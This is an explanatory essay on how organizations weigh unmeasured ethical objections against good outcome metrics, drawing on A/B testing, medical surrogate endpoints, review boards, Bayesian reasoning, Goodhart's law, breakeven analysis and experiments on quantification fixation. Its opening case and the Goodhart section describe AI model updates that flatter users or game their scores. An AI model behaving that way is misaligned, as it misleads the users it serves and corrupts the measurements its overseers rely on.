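# How organizations weigh qualitative ethical objections against favorable outcome metrics

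## The decision: good numbers, unmeasured objections

Companies, hospitals and public agencies judge many decisions by numbers. Sometimes the numbers look good, but somebody objects for reasons that nobody has measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. An update to ChatGPT did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some of the company's expert testers said that the new model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, began withdrawing it within days, and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision.

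The testers had a qualitative objection, meaning a reason against a decision that people state in words and has no agreed measure. The outcome metrics, which are the numbers an organization uses to judge whether a product, treatment or policy is working, favored the decision. How much the objection should count against the metrics depends partly on what the metrics leave out and partly on what kind of objection it is.

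### What metrics are for

A university teacher who marks an essay usually gives it a letter grade and some written comments. The student learns far more from the comments. But a law school that has never met the student can average the grade with forty others and rank the result against thousands of applicants, which it can't do with the comments. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses this example in *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) to show what an organization gains from a number and what it discards to get one. Sociologists call this process commensuration, which Espeland and Stevens define in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) as the comparison of different things by a common metric.

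Metrics also let an organization delegate decisions. In the United States, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is over the limit. Some people are impaired below that level and others are fine above it, as Nguyen points out, but officers with breathalyzers can all apply the standard and get about the same result. Nobody has a way of judging impairment itself at that scale. Similarly, a company with hundreds of product teams can let each team decide on its own launches if it holds them all to the same metric.

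Following a metric also helps with accountability, because a manager who may overrule it on a feeling may also overrule it to please a friend. Theodore Porter, the historian who wrote *Trust in Numbers*, applies this point to democracy in a Triple Canopy interview, *The Greatest Number*, arguing that nobody can get special treatment where officials must follow rule-bound numbers. When Congress suspected favoritism at the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds art with public money, it imposed ticket sales, a measure that any outsider could understand. But ticket sales are a poor guide to good art, and Nguyen, who retells the episode, notes that the change filtered out the judgment of people who knew the field. A review of Porter's book, Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, concludes that trust in numbers sometimes depends less on how solid the numbers are than on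 the needs of the experts and clients who use them.

### Tests, proxies and review boards

An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the metrics. Half the users might see the existing version (A) and half the new one (B), and the estimated effect is the average of the metric under B minus its average under A. Since chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise organizations to settle on a single number, the "overall evaluation criterion", that includes the trade-offs between revenue, satisfaction and other goals. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for example, the criterion was more revenue per user without damage to engagement. Adding extra links to advertisements raised revenue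 but made the user metrics worse. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search to offset the space the links took up, and the feature earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on the user metrics. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

The best argument for all this testing is how often people misjudge ideas. Only a third of the ideas that teams tested on Microsoft's platform improved the metric they were supposed to improve. Kohavi and Longbotham conclude that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas", and they put personal opinion, including expert opinion, at the bottom of the hierarchy of evidence. Anyone who sides with OpenAI's testers has to address the one-third figure, but it measures the judgment of people who propose ideas. A team believed in each idea tested, and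 a colleague who objected to all of them would have been right about two times in three, if being right means only that the idea failed to improve its metric. This low success rate is a good reason to run tests, but not a reason to trust them about harms they cannot detect.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require that an experimental metric be measurable in the short term, computable, sensitive and timely. A loss of trust that builds over a year does not meet these requirements, and neither does a sense that a product's tone is wrong, until someone turns it into a score. People who run these tests know well that short-term metrics can mislead. If a search engine gets worse, users have to type more queries to find anything, so its share of all queries rises during a two-week test, but the users leave later. Kohavi and Longbotham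 recommend counting visits per user instead.

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured by clicks, time spent or return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, uses the word more narrowly for actions on a single item, such as a click or a comment, and calls the choice to come back "retention". Platforms have a solid commercial reason to pursue engagement under either definition. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order instead of feeds that rely on predicted engagement. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

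Launch experiments are bad at detecting whether users are better off. They typically run for one or two weeks, and Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom move satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. When a test shows no effect on well-being, the new ranking may have done no harm, or the test may have been too small to detect it. Users' clicks may also be a poor guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that work hard to please them. They blame the assumption that what users do shows what users want.

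Medicine has an older version of the same problem. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or clinical measure that a trial uses in place of what patients care about, such as survival. HTA Glossary's *surrogate endpoint* uses the standard example of blood pressure. Patients have no direct interest in the reading, but high pressure is a risk factor for strokes and heart attacks, and a trial that waited for those would need long follow-up. US health agencies grade surrogates by how much evidence ties them to the real outcome. In the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a "validated" surrogate has strong clinical data behind it and can support drug approval without further proof of benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. It can support accelerated approval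 for a serious disease, and regulators have required later trials to confirm that patients actually benefit.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981), part of the online code of federal regulations, sets out the American rules for trials of drugs, medical devices and similar products. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Approval takes a majority of the members present. If the board refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and the institution's own officials may not approve the study anyway. A qualitative objection can therefore stop a project with excellent projected results. However, the general federal policy on human subjects, in eCFR's *To what does this policy apply?*,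 covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, which leaves out most tests that a company runs on its own website with its own money.

### Predictions and principles

Suppose a supermarket replaces most of its cashiers with self-service tills, and the average wait falls. A cashier objects that older customers will start shopping elsewhere. This is a predictive objection, a claim that the metric misses a harm that will show up later. The manager can check the loyalty-card records in six months to see whether the older customers have gone.

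Suppose a father reads his daughter's diary, learns that other pupils are bullying her, and gets the school to stop it. She is still angry that he read it. This is an objection of principle, meaning that she thinks the act was wrong even if its outcomes were good. He can't answer her by pointing out that the bullying has ended, or with any later measurement, because she never said that reading the diary would turn out badly. He could argue that a child in danger has a weaker claim to privacy, or he could admit that he should have asked.

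An organization can tell which kind of objection it faces by asking the objector whether they would withdraw it if the harm they expect never came. The cashier should say yes, but the daughter will say no.

Waiting long enough sometimes settles a predictive objection. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen relative to a comparison group. A team that measured only for the length of a normal launch test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the complaints against those videos.

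Many complaints combine a prediction that can be tested with an objection that measurement can't settle. A teacher might say of classroom cameras that have raised test scores that the children will stop asking questions and that nobody consulted their parents. The school can count the questions. If the count holds steady, the prediction was wrong, but the parents still haven't been consulted. The school can easily treat the whole complaint as answered at that point, because the only part it measured came out in its favor. The opposite mistake is to treat the whole complaint as an ethical objection and never count the questions.

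Research ethics deliberately separates ethical objections from expected benefits. The *Belmont Report*, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects, lists respect for persons separately from beneficence, and informed consent separately from the assessment of risks and benefits. HHS, the US health department, says its human-subjects regulations are based largely on that report. Under the drug-trial rules, a review board must also find both that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and that the researchers will seek informed consent. Outside narrow exceptions such as emergency research, greater benefits do not make up for a lack of consent. Under the same rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, so someone who predicts that a line of research will harm society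 has to raise that concern elsewhere.

A person who objects on principle is refusing commensuration, the measurement of different things on a common scale. Espeland and Stevens argue that claiming something is incommensurable has political as well as intellectual stakes. The claim can be entirely sincere, but it is also convenient in a negotiation because it excuses the speaker from saying what they would accept in exchange. A manager may have trouble telling whether the claim is sincere or tactical.

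### How an objection loses

Some objections don't affect a decision because nobody voices them. People stay silent out of fear of the boss, but also out of uncertainty. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, observes that odd-feeling models are common during development, that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky". A tester who suspects they are imagining a problem has good reason not to report it. OpenAI's testers did mention a feeling that something was off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, during hands-on testing.

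In other cases, people raise objections but the organization does not treat them as evidence. Nguyen once asked a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined good art for its training data. The team had used Netflix engagement hours. Nguyen objected that this might select for addictiveness. The researcher replied that the team would gladly use a better large dataset if he could show them one, so his objection alone could not change their choice. Something similar happens with grading software. Teachers can type notes in a blank box, but what they write has mostly disappeared by the time senior administrators look at the averages.

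An organization can also agree to consider an objection only after someone turns it into a metric, which may change what the objection is about. In *From Values to Value*, van Bommel, Rasche and Spicer trace such a change in sustainability reporting, in which companies publish their social and environmental record. The reporting began as a matter of moral values, but as common metrics took over, the emphasis moved to strategic value for the firm. The researchers describe the result as a "crowding out of morality".

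Finally, the people in charge can accept an objection as evidence and still decide that the numbers outweigh it. OpenAI's managers did this when they decided not to hold back an update on the testers' impressions alone. Overruling an objection this way is fine if the evidence is weighed correctly. Some objections are mistaken, and a company that never overruled any would give every employee a veto.

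An ethical objection can fail to change a decision because nobody raised it, because the organization discarded it, or because the organization considered it but misjudged its weight. These failures look alike from outside, since the product ships in every case, but they need different remedies. If people stayed silent, the organization needs to ask them directly and protect them when they answer. If it discarded what it heard, it needs different rules about what counts as evidence, because encouraging people to speak up will only produce more objections that it discards. If it considered the objection and got the balance wrong, the dispute is over how much weight the objection deserved. Investigators who report only that "staff had concerns" have not yet found out which failure occurred.

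### The objections nobody remembers

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of sources. Theorists have asked how much an unmeasured consideration should count, and psychologists have tested in the laboratory how people treat information presented as numbers. Clinical trials have followed patients whose surrogate endpoints improved. Facebook's experiment on the emotions of unwitting users led to a public dispute about consent. Other sources include internal company documents, many of them from court cases; field studies of employees who speak up; AI companies' accounts of their own releases; tests of review methods; and the written rules of companies and governments.

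Much of this material, especially the case studies, is biased toward objections that proved correct. Suppose managers overrule a hundred predictive objections and ten turn out to be right. Those ten cases end in recalls, lawsuits and long public explanations. In the other ninety, the products work, and a year later nobody remembers that anyone objected. Someone who reads only the public explanations will find ten correct objections and may conclude that objectors are always right, when in this example they are right a tenth of the time. The explanations show what share of disasters followed a warning, but a manager who receives a warning needs to know what share of warnings are followed by disaster, which can be far smaller.

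OpenAI published its account because the launch went badly. It includes no count of earlier updates that testers disliked but users were happy with, and if odd-feeling models are as common as Interconnects suggests, there may have been several. Successful objections are also missing from the evidence, because when a warning stops a launch, usually nobody learns whether the harm would have happened. Advocates of metrics choose their examples too. Near the start of their book, Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing advertising experiment that produced a large gain, and they say a simple feature achieves one of that size only once every few years.

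Laboratory experiments suffer less from this because the experimenter picks the cases before anyone knows the outcomes. Clinical trials also suffer less, because they record what happens to patients whether or not anybody objected. A company could similarly log every predictive objection at launch, with the harm the objector expects and a date to check, and then review them all, including those whose predicted harm never occurred. The log wouldn't help with objections of principle, since there would be no result to check.

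## Theory: how much weight an unmeasured objection deserves

After a few years of keeping such a log, a company would know roughly how often its objectors are right. It could then treat a new predictive objection the way a doctor treats a positive test, as evidence that raises the estimated chance of harm by a calculable amount. Objections of principle can't be treated this way, and economists and their critics have argued for decades about whether such objections belong in a calculation at all.

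### What a tester's flag is worth

In this invented example, a company ships frequent updates to a chatbot, and 5% of them do harm that takes months to appear. Every update goes through a two-week A/B test of engagement. The test can't detect slow harm, so the results look good either way. Some testers also try each update by hand. They flag 60% of the harmful updates as feeling wrong, along with 15% of the harmless ones. Over 2,000 updates, that gives:

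| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 285 | 345 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,615 | 1,655 |
| All updates | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Of the 345 flagged updates, 60 are harmful, so a flag raises the chance of harm from 5% to about 17%. A flagged update is still probably harmless, but whether to ship it also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the company holds back everything the testers flag, it delays 285 harmless updates to stop 60 harmful ones, or 4.75 harmless updates for each harmful one. Holding back is therefore right if shipping a harmful update is more than 4.75 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Without any flags, the company would have to delay 1,900 harmless updates to stop 100 harmful ones, and the threshold would be 19.

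This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up when the harm is real than when it isn't. Here the odds of harm start at 1 to 19. Testers flag harmful updates four times as often as harmless ones, so a flag moves the odds to 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. If a second tester with the same record flags the update independently, the odds go to 16 to 19, a chance of about 46%. If the second tester is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 17%. If testers flagged 60% of harmful updates and 60% of harmless ones, a flag would leave the odds unchanged, however strongly the testers felt.

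The A/B test has a likelihood ratio of one for this harm, meaning that harmful and harmless updates are equally likely to pass. If 5% of all updates are harmful and 80% of both kinds pass, then the share of harmful updates among those that pass is still 5%. The good result is therefore not evidence against the testers' complaint, which is the only evidence about slow harm. Running the test on ten times as many users would measure engagement more precisely but would not provide any more information about the harm. The good result still matters to the decision because an update that raises revenue is more expensive to delay, but it doesn't change how likely the harm is.

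Real metrics often detect some of the harm but not all of it. Suppose only 40% of harmful updates pass the test. A pass then lowers the chance of harm from 5% to 2.6%. If a tester flags an update that has passed, the chance rises to 9.5% instead of 17%, assuming testers are equally good at spotting the harms that the test misses. So a manager who wants to overrule a flag by pointing to the metric should first say how much more often the metric would have dropped if the objector were right. If it would have been no more likely to drop in that case, the metric is no reason to doubt the objector.

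The main weakness of this calculation is that few companies know the rates. If only 1% of updates are harmful, the same flag raises the chance of harm to just under 4%, and holding back makes sense only if harm is at least about 25 times as bad as delay. After a hundred updates, a company's log would contain perhaps five harmful ones and three correct flags, which is not much to estimate the rates from. Managers will mostly be guessing, but a rough guess is better than giving the flag no weight because it came without a number. That habit is related to quantification fixation, the tendency to favor the option that is better on whichever attribute is expressed as a number.

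### Goodhart's law

The 5% in the example describes an update picked at random, but companies build several versions and ship the one that scores best. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy. Statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated Goodhart's law in the form most people know, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

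Part of the effect is luck. Suppose each version's score is its real quality plus an error, and that quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best scorer out of ten versions will score about 2.2 points above average, and the best out of a hundred about 3.5 points above, but in both cases only half of that gain is real. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the real share of the winner's gain stays fixed in models of this sort as more candidates compete, so the error keeps growing in absolute terms. The winner is still the best version to ship, but it isn't as good as its score suggests, and its score is probably more exaggerated than any other version's.

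Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one version in a thousand uses a trick, such as constant flattery, that adds ten points to its score and leaves users worse off. A team that tries two versions has a 0.2% chance of including that one, while a team that tries all thousand will include it and almost certainly choose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on the "tail" of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the gap takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the strong form as a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers, so that selecting more strictly for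 high scores makes the expected result worse.

These proofs are about limits and depend partly on simplifying assumptions. One is that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that the conclusion doesn't change when extreme values are rare in both the goal and the error. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which selection does go too far.

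*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can fail to track its goal. Luck is one of them, which they call "regressional". In the "extremal" variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. In the "causal" variant, the measure and the goal rose together only because something else drove both, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. This is one way a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint without helping patients. In the "adversarial" variant, somebody games the measure. Only the adversarial variant requires bad faith, so a manager who trusts the team completely still has reason to doubt the score.

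A version that beat a hundred rivals therefore needs more scrutiny than one that narrowly beat the current product, even though its numbers look better. Suppose 10% of versions that win this way are harmful, instead of 5%. A tester's flag then raises the chance of harm to about 31%, and holding the version back is right if the harm would be more than 2.25 times as bad as the delay.

Metrics can still be useful. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and it recommends checking a proxy under the same selection pressure it will face in use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an AI agent with an imperfect measure of its goal can still improve on the status quo if its capabilities are limited enough, a result it names Goldilocks' Law. The same probably holds for companies. Goodhart's law poses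 little risk to a company that compares two versions of a page and keeps the better one, but much more to a company that lets software search millions of variations for the highest engagement.

### Breakeven analysis

The obvious remedy for an unmeasured objection is to measure it. Cost-benefit analysis tries to do this by giving every effect a dollar value and adding them up. US regulators have worked this way for decades. Executive Order 13563 requires agencies to quantify benefits and costs as accurately as possible, but also lets them consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, including fairness and human dignity. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Cass Sunstein (2014) asks how an agency can do both. He had faced the question himself from 2009 to 2012 as head of the White House office that reviews regulations.

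Sunstein's answer is breakeven analysis. The analyst adds up the effects that have a price, then works out how large the unpriced effects would have to be to change the decision. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has recommended this since 2003 in Circular A-4, its instructions on regulatory analysis.

The US Justice Department used break-even analysis for a 2010 rule on public toilets. The rule required enough clear space beside a toilet for wheelchair users to move across from the side, which is safer and often means they don't need help. For single-user rooms with outward-opening doors, the costs were $454 million higher than the benefits the department could price, or about $32.6 million a year for 54 years with interest. The department estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the shortfall was just under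 5 cents a visit. The rule therefore breaks even if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation are worth 5 cents a visit to the person concerned, and the department could judge whether they were worth that much without setting an exact value on them.

The decision was less clear for toilet rooms with inward-opening doors. They cost more to alter and fewer people would use them, so the shortfall was $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 per use. Many people would gladly pay that to avoid needing help in a toilet. But the same money would protect far more dignity in the other rooms, which nobody would have known without dividing the shortfall by the number of uses.

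The method works less well when nobody can say whether the benefit reaches the breakeven point. Sunstein imagines a $5 billion regulation meant to prevent a financial crisis that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the chance of a crisis by half a percentage point, but nobody knows whether it does. Sunstein suggests looking for an upper or lower bound on the benefit, or for a similar effect that already has a price. The official value of a statistical life, about $9 million when Sunstein was writing, can serve as an upper bound for many harms short of death. Where neither approach helps, analysts can only state what one would have to believe for the rule to be worth it.

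Breakeven analysis is still useful, because outsiders can check it. In a draft of the article, Sunstein says that a $470 million rule against prison rape would break even by preventing 1,600 rapes, if preventing each one is valued at $500,000. Any reader can divide the two amounts and find that the correct figure is 940. By contrast, the Transportation Department required rear-view cameras in cars although the benefits it could price fell at least $200 million short of the costs. It cited, among other things, the anguish of parents who might run over their own children. The decision may well have been right, but the department did no formal breakeven analysis, so critics have no calculation to check.

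The method also works for unpriced costs, which are the usual subject of objections to a product launch. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example of Sunstein's in which a project has $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. The project is worth doing unless its unquantified costs exceed $5 million. Similarly, if an update would earn a company $2 million and reach 10 million users, it breaks even at an average harm of 20 cents per user. The average would also be 20 cents if the update did $100,000 of harm to each of 20 people and none to anyone else. An objector who worries about a few vulnerable users can therefore say how many would have to be harmed that badly to cancel out the gain.

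Breakeven analysis can also become an excuse not to measure harm. *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (Revesz, 2014) supports the method unless it diverts attention and resources from measurement. For example, a company might write that "the harm would have to exceed 20 cents per user" and then never survey its users to find out whether it does.

Official guidance has gone back and forth on how visible unpriced effects should be. The 2023 revision of OMB's *Circular A-4* told agencies to express a regulation's side effects in money where possible, then in physical units, and otherwise to present them as unquantified. It held side effects to the same standards of analysis as the obvious ones. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the revision also called for a prominent summary table of important unquantified effects. Kenkel objected that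 the draft's treatment of unpriced effects departed from standard practice. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in early 2025 and restored the 2003 text, which still includes breakeven analysis. Guidance can't ensure that agencies look for unpriced effects, however. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, complains that US agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are now rolling back.

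The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 encouraged agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft, warns in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that this combines efficiency and fairness in a single total. Cordes doesn't object to measuring fairness, but worries that readers of the total can't see that anyone made a judgment about it. Cordes would rather show who gains and who loses separately and leave the weighing to decision-makers. A company that uses a single launch score faces the same problem.

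### The case against pricing

Steven Kelman's 1981 critique, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that some acts are wrong even when their benefits exceed their costs. Suppose the police can't catch any of the thieves in a city, so they frame an innocent man. Nobody ever finds out, and thefts fall by enough to outweigh his suffering. Someone who judges only by total satisfaction has to approve, but most people would object even if the police had counted every cost. Kelman does not treat rights and duties as absolute. When they conflict, people have to deliberate, but their deliberation includes considerations that no comparison of costs and benefits contains.

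Kelman also criticizes the prices themselves. Economists infer the value of quiet from the discount on houses near airports, but the people who buy those houses are the ones who mind noise least. The price of a thing also depends on who already has a right to it. Most people would demand far more to give up a mountain view than they would pay to get one. So an analyst using cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a homeowner should have a right to the view must first assume an answer to know which price to use.

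Putting a price on something may also change its value. Praise, for example, is worth little once someone has paid for it, even to the buyer. Kelman thinks that declaring a thing "not for sale" protects its value, and that repeatedly asking people how much money they would take for their vote would eventually persuade some of them that it was worth less than they had thought. Kelman supports this prediction about human behavior with anecdotes. The prediction seems plausible for votes and friendship, but it seems less plausible that the Justice Department's 5-cent figure makes anybody respect wheelchair users less.

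Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that lives, health and nature have no meaningful price, and that analyses which assign them one tend to favor whatever is easy to count, usually the costs to industry. They also object on grounds of rights. A worker may accept a risk in return for higher wages, but that doesn't entitle a factory to impose the same risk on its neighbors at the same price. Sunstein concedes part of this. If a survey found that wheelchair users would pay $200 a year for access to public bathrooms, charging them for it would make no sense, because the law gives them access as a right.

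Espeland and Stevens analyze commensuration as a form of power, focusing more on what it does to people than on whether it gets values wrong. The toilet rule is an example, although there the numbers helped the weaker party. A woman who says she was humiliated when a stranger lifted her onto a toilet is complaining about how others treat her. The analysis converts her complaint into a number of uses multiplied by a number of cents, which a large enough saving on construction could outweigh. Whoever chose to measure it in cents per use decided, without her involvement, that building costs can outweigh humiliation like hers.

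Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answered Kelman in the next issue of the same magazine. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong asks readers to imagine that cleaner air would save one asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminate 1,000 jobs, and then to imagine the same choice with the numbers reversed. The two choices are morally different, and only the numbers distinguish them. DeLong adds that one person's right is another person's duty, so anyone who asserts a right ought to say who will pay for it. If every group can declare its own special value exempt from discussions of cost, the groups have no way to settle a conflict except by fighting. This warning applies to a company in which any employee can call an objection a matter of principle.

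Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, argued more bluntly in the same set of replies that refusing to calculate can kill people. If one safety program saves a life for every $1 million and another for every $50 million, moving $50 million from the second to the first saves 49 more lives, but nobody will notice without doing the calculation. They also suspected that officials could hide favors to special interests by claiming that it is degrading to spell out a trade-off.

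### Does refusing to price imply a price?

Kelman anticipated the most common reply, which is that regulators who adopt a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives are implicitly valuing each life at $10 million or more. Sunstein likewise argues that society will spend some specific amount on any goal, so it may as well choose the amount knowingly.

Kelman answers that the number played no causal role. In a cost-benefit analysis, the price is set first and determines the result, whereas regulators who deliberate without a common measure may learn their "price" only afterwards, when someone else calculates it. This is probably right as a description of how people think, but it doesn't defeat the reply. A hospital that spends $10 million to save one patient and refuses to spend $100,000 to save another has let somebody die for no good reason, even if nobody was thinking in numbers.

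The reply therefore succeeds for predictive objections. The predicted harm has some size and probability, delay has some downside, and a manager who doesn't compare them will still either ship or wait. The objector is better off giving a rough estimate than insisting that the harm can't be measured, because the manager may otherwise treat it as zero.

The reply has much less force against objections of principle. Suppose a company turns down a feature worth $2 million because it would involve reading users' private messages without asking them. By its logic, the company values its users' consent at $2 million or more. The economist Robert Solow, who also answered Kelman, suggests reading "willingness to sacrifice" wherever economists write "willingness to pay", and the company did sacrifice $2 million. But if it would also have refused $20 million and $200 million, the $2 million figure is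 only the size of the offer, and refusing it doesn't imply that the company would accept a larger one.

Asking users what their privacy is worth would not settle whether they have a right to be asked before the company reads their messages. They might pay a dollar to stop the company and demand a thousand dollars to allow it, and an analyst can't choose between those figures without first deciding whether users have that right.

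Defenders of cost-benefit analysis mostly accept that some principles take priority over the calculation. Solow points out that treatises on the subject say so, and Sunstein allows that the prohibition of torture may be one such principle. But Sunstein thinks these constraints don't help with ordinary regulation, where trade-offs are inevitable. Since Kelman agrees that most rights can be overridden, the disagreement is over how many principles should take priority and how much it takes to override one. The implied-price reply doesn't settle that, but it can be used to press objectors to acknowledge what is lost by following their principle, and who loses it. Someone who blocks a medical study because the patients haven't consented should be able to give that reason to the people who will wait longer for the treatment.

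Numbers can also help an organization find a way to satisfy a principle. The company with the messaging feature could estimate how asking permission would affect its business. For example, asking might take six weeks, and a third of users might refuse. The company can calculate these effects without putting a monetary value on the right to be asked. If the effects turn out to be small, it can ask permission without having to settle whether rights can be valued in money.

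## Laboratory experiments on numbers and judgment

A manager who uses Bayes' rule or breakeven analysis gives an objection a definite weight, even if a rough one. Most managers probably use neither, and decide after looking at the numbers and listening to the objection. Psychologists have studied such decisions by giving the same facts to some people as numbers and to others as words or pictures.

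Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, report 21 such experiments with over 23,000 participants. They preregistered all of them, which means they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes, and chance decided which attribute they saw as a number. Twenty of the experiments tested whether this changed people's choices, and in all twenty the choices shifted toward the option that was better on the numbered attribute, although one result narrowly missed statistical significance. This is quantification fixation. In the eight main experiments, the shift ranged from 9 to 30 percentage points:

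| Decision | Option | Chosen when its strong point was a number | Chosen when its weak point was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Paid hiring | Better math score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
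| Charity, in person | Better finances | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, US sample | Better finances | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park project, easy numbers | Greater benefit | 84.1% | 75.0% |

### The same facts in two formats

In the promotion experiment, 2,000 people imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. When participants saw the chance of advancing as a number and the chance of staying in words, 44.2% promoted the engineer who was likelier to advance. When the formats were swapped, 21.8% did.

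Two further groups saw both attributes in the same format. In the group that saw only numbers, 27.9% chose that engineer, compared with 32.7% in the group that saw only words, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that people had a fairly stable preference, which mixing the formats shifted in either direction. All the groups had the same information, because the researchers told them what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" meant 95%.

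The conference experiment comes closest to an ethical concern. Participants played a manager at a financial firm choosing between two sites. A committee had scored each site from 1 to 5 on how well connected it was and on the environmental consequences of holding a large meeting there. One site scored 5 for connectedness and 3 for sustainability, and the other had the reverse. Everyone had a key showing that 5 meant "excellent" and 3 meant "moderate". The greener site was chosen by 22.0% of participants when its sustainability was described as excellent and by 39.2% when it was shown as a 5. Most participants chose the better-connected site in both cases.

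In another experiment, people hired one of two real workers and earned 5 cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw how each candidate had scored in a math game and in a game about judging angles, with one score shown as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The math score was the better predictor of trivia performance. People who saw it as a bar relied on it less and earned about 6% less, 26 cents on average instead of 28. A bias toward numbers therefore did no damage when the better predictor was shown as a number, but it is a problem for an organization whose metric is the worse predictor.

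### Why numbers are easier to use

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to "comparison fluency", the ease with which people can use information to judge differences. People can easily see that 5 is 2 more than 3, but to compare "excellent" with "moderate", they have to look up or imagine a value for each word and then subtract.

If this is right, awkward numbers should weaken the effect. In the park experiment, 2,000 people chose between two projects for a city budget, one with greater benefit to the community and one with greater efficiency. Some saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy numbers, 84.1% chose the project with the greater benefit when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward numbers, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the effect reversed slightly.

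In a sample of 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population, the effect was also larger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but scores on a short math test made no difference. Product managers and data scientists are presumably very comfortable with numbers, so they may be more prone to quantification fixation than the average participant, though none of these experiments recruited them specifically.

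The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe tests of several rival explanations. About the same share of people rated cost as more important than travel time whether cost was a number (72.4%) or not (76.4%), so they don't seem to take a number as a sign that an attribute is important. A range such as $25 to $45 worked as well as a single price, which suggests that the appeal of numbers isn't their precision. Misreading the pictures doesn't explain the effect either, since 77.6% of people in one experiment correctly saw that the differences were the same size in both formats. A forced ten-second delay, meant to make people think, did not remove the effect. People remembered numbers slightly better, but this did not account for their choices. Chang and colleagues did not test whether people trust numbers more than words, or believe that experts do, which could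 matter a great deal in a company.

The bias can affect yes-or-no decisions about a single option as well as side-by-side comparisons, though not every time. This matters because launch decisions often concern a single product. In one supplementary experiment, each of 1,000 people saw one hotel and said whether they would book it. For the expensive hotel, 72.4% said yes when its five-star rating was shown as a number and its price as a row of cash symbols, and 40.2% said yes when the formats were swapped. The format made no difference for the cheap hotel.

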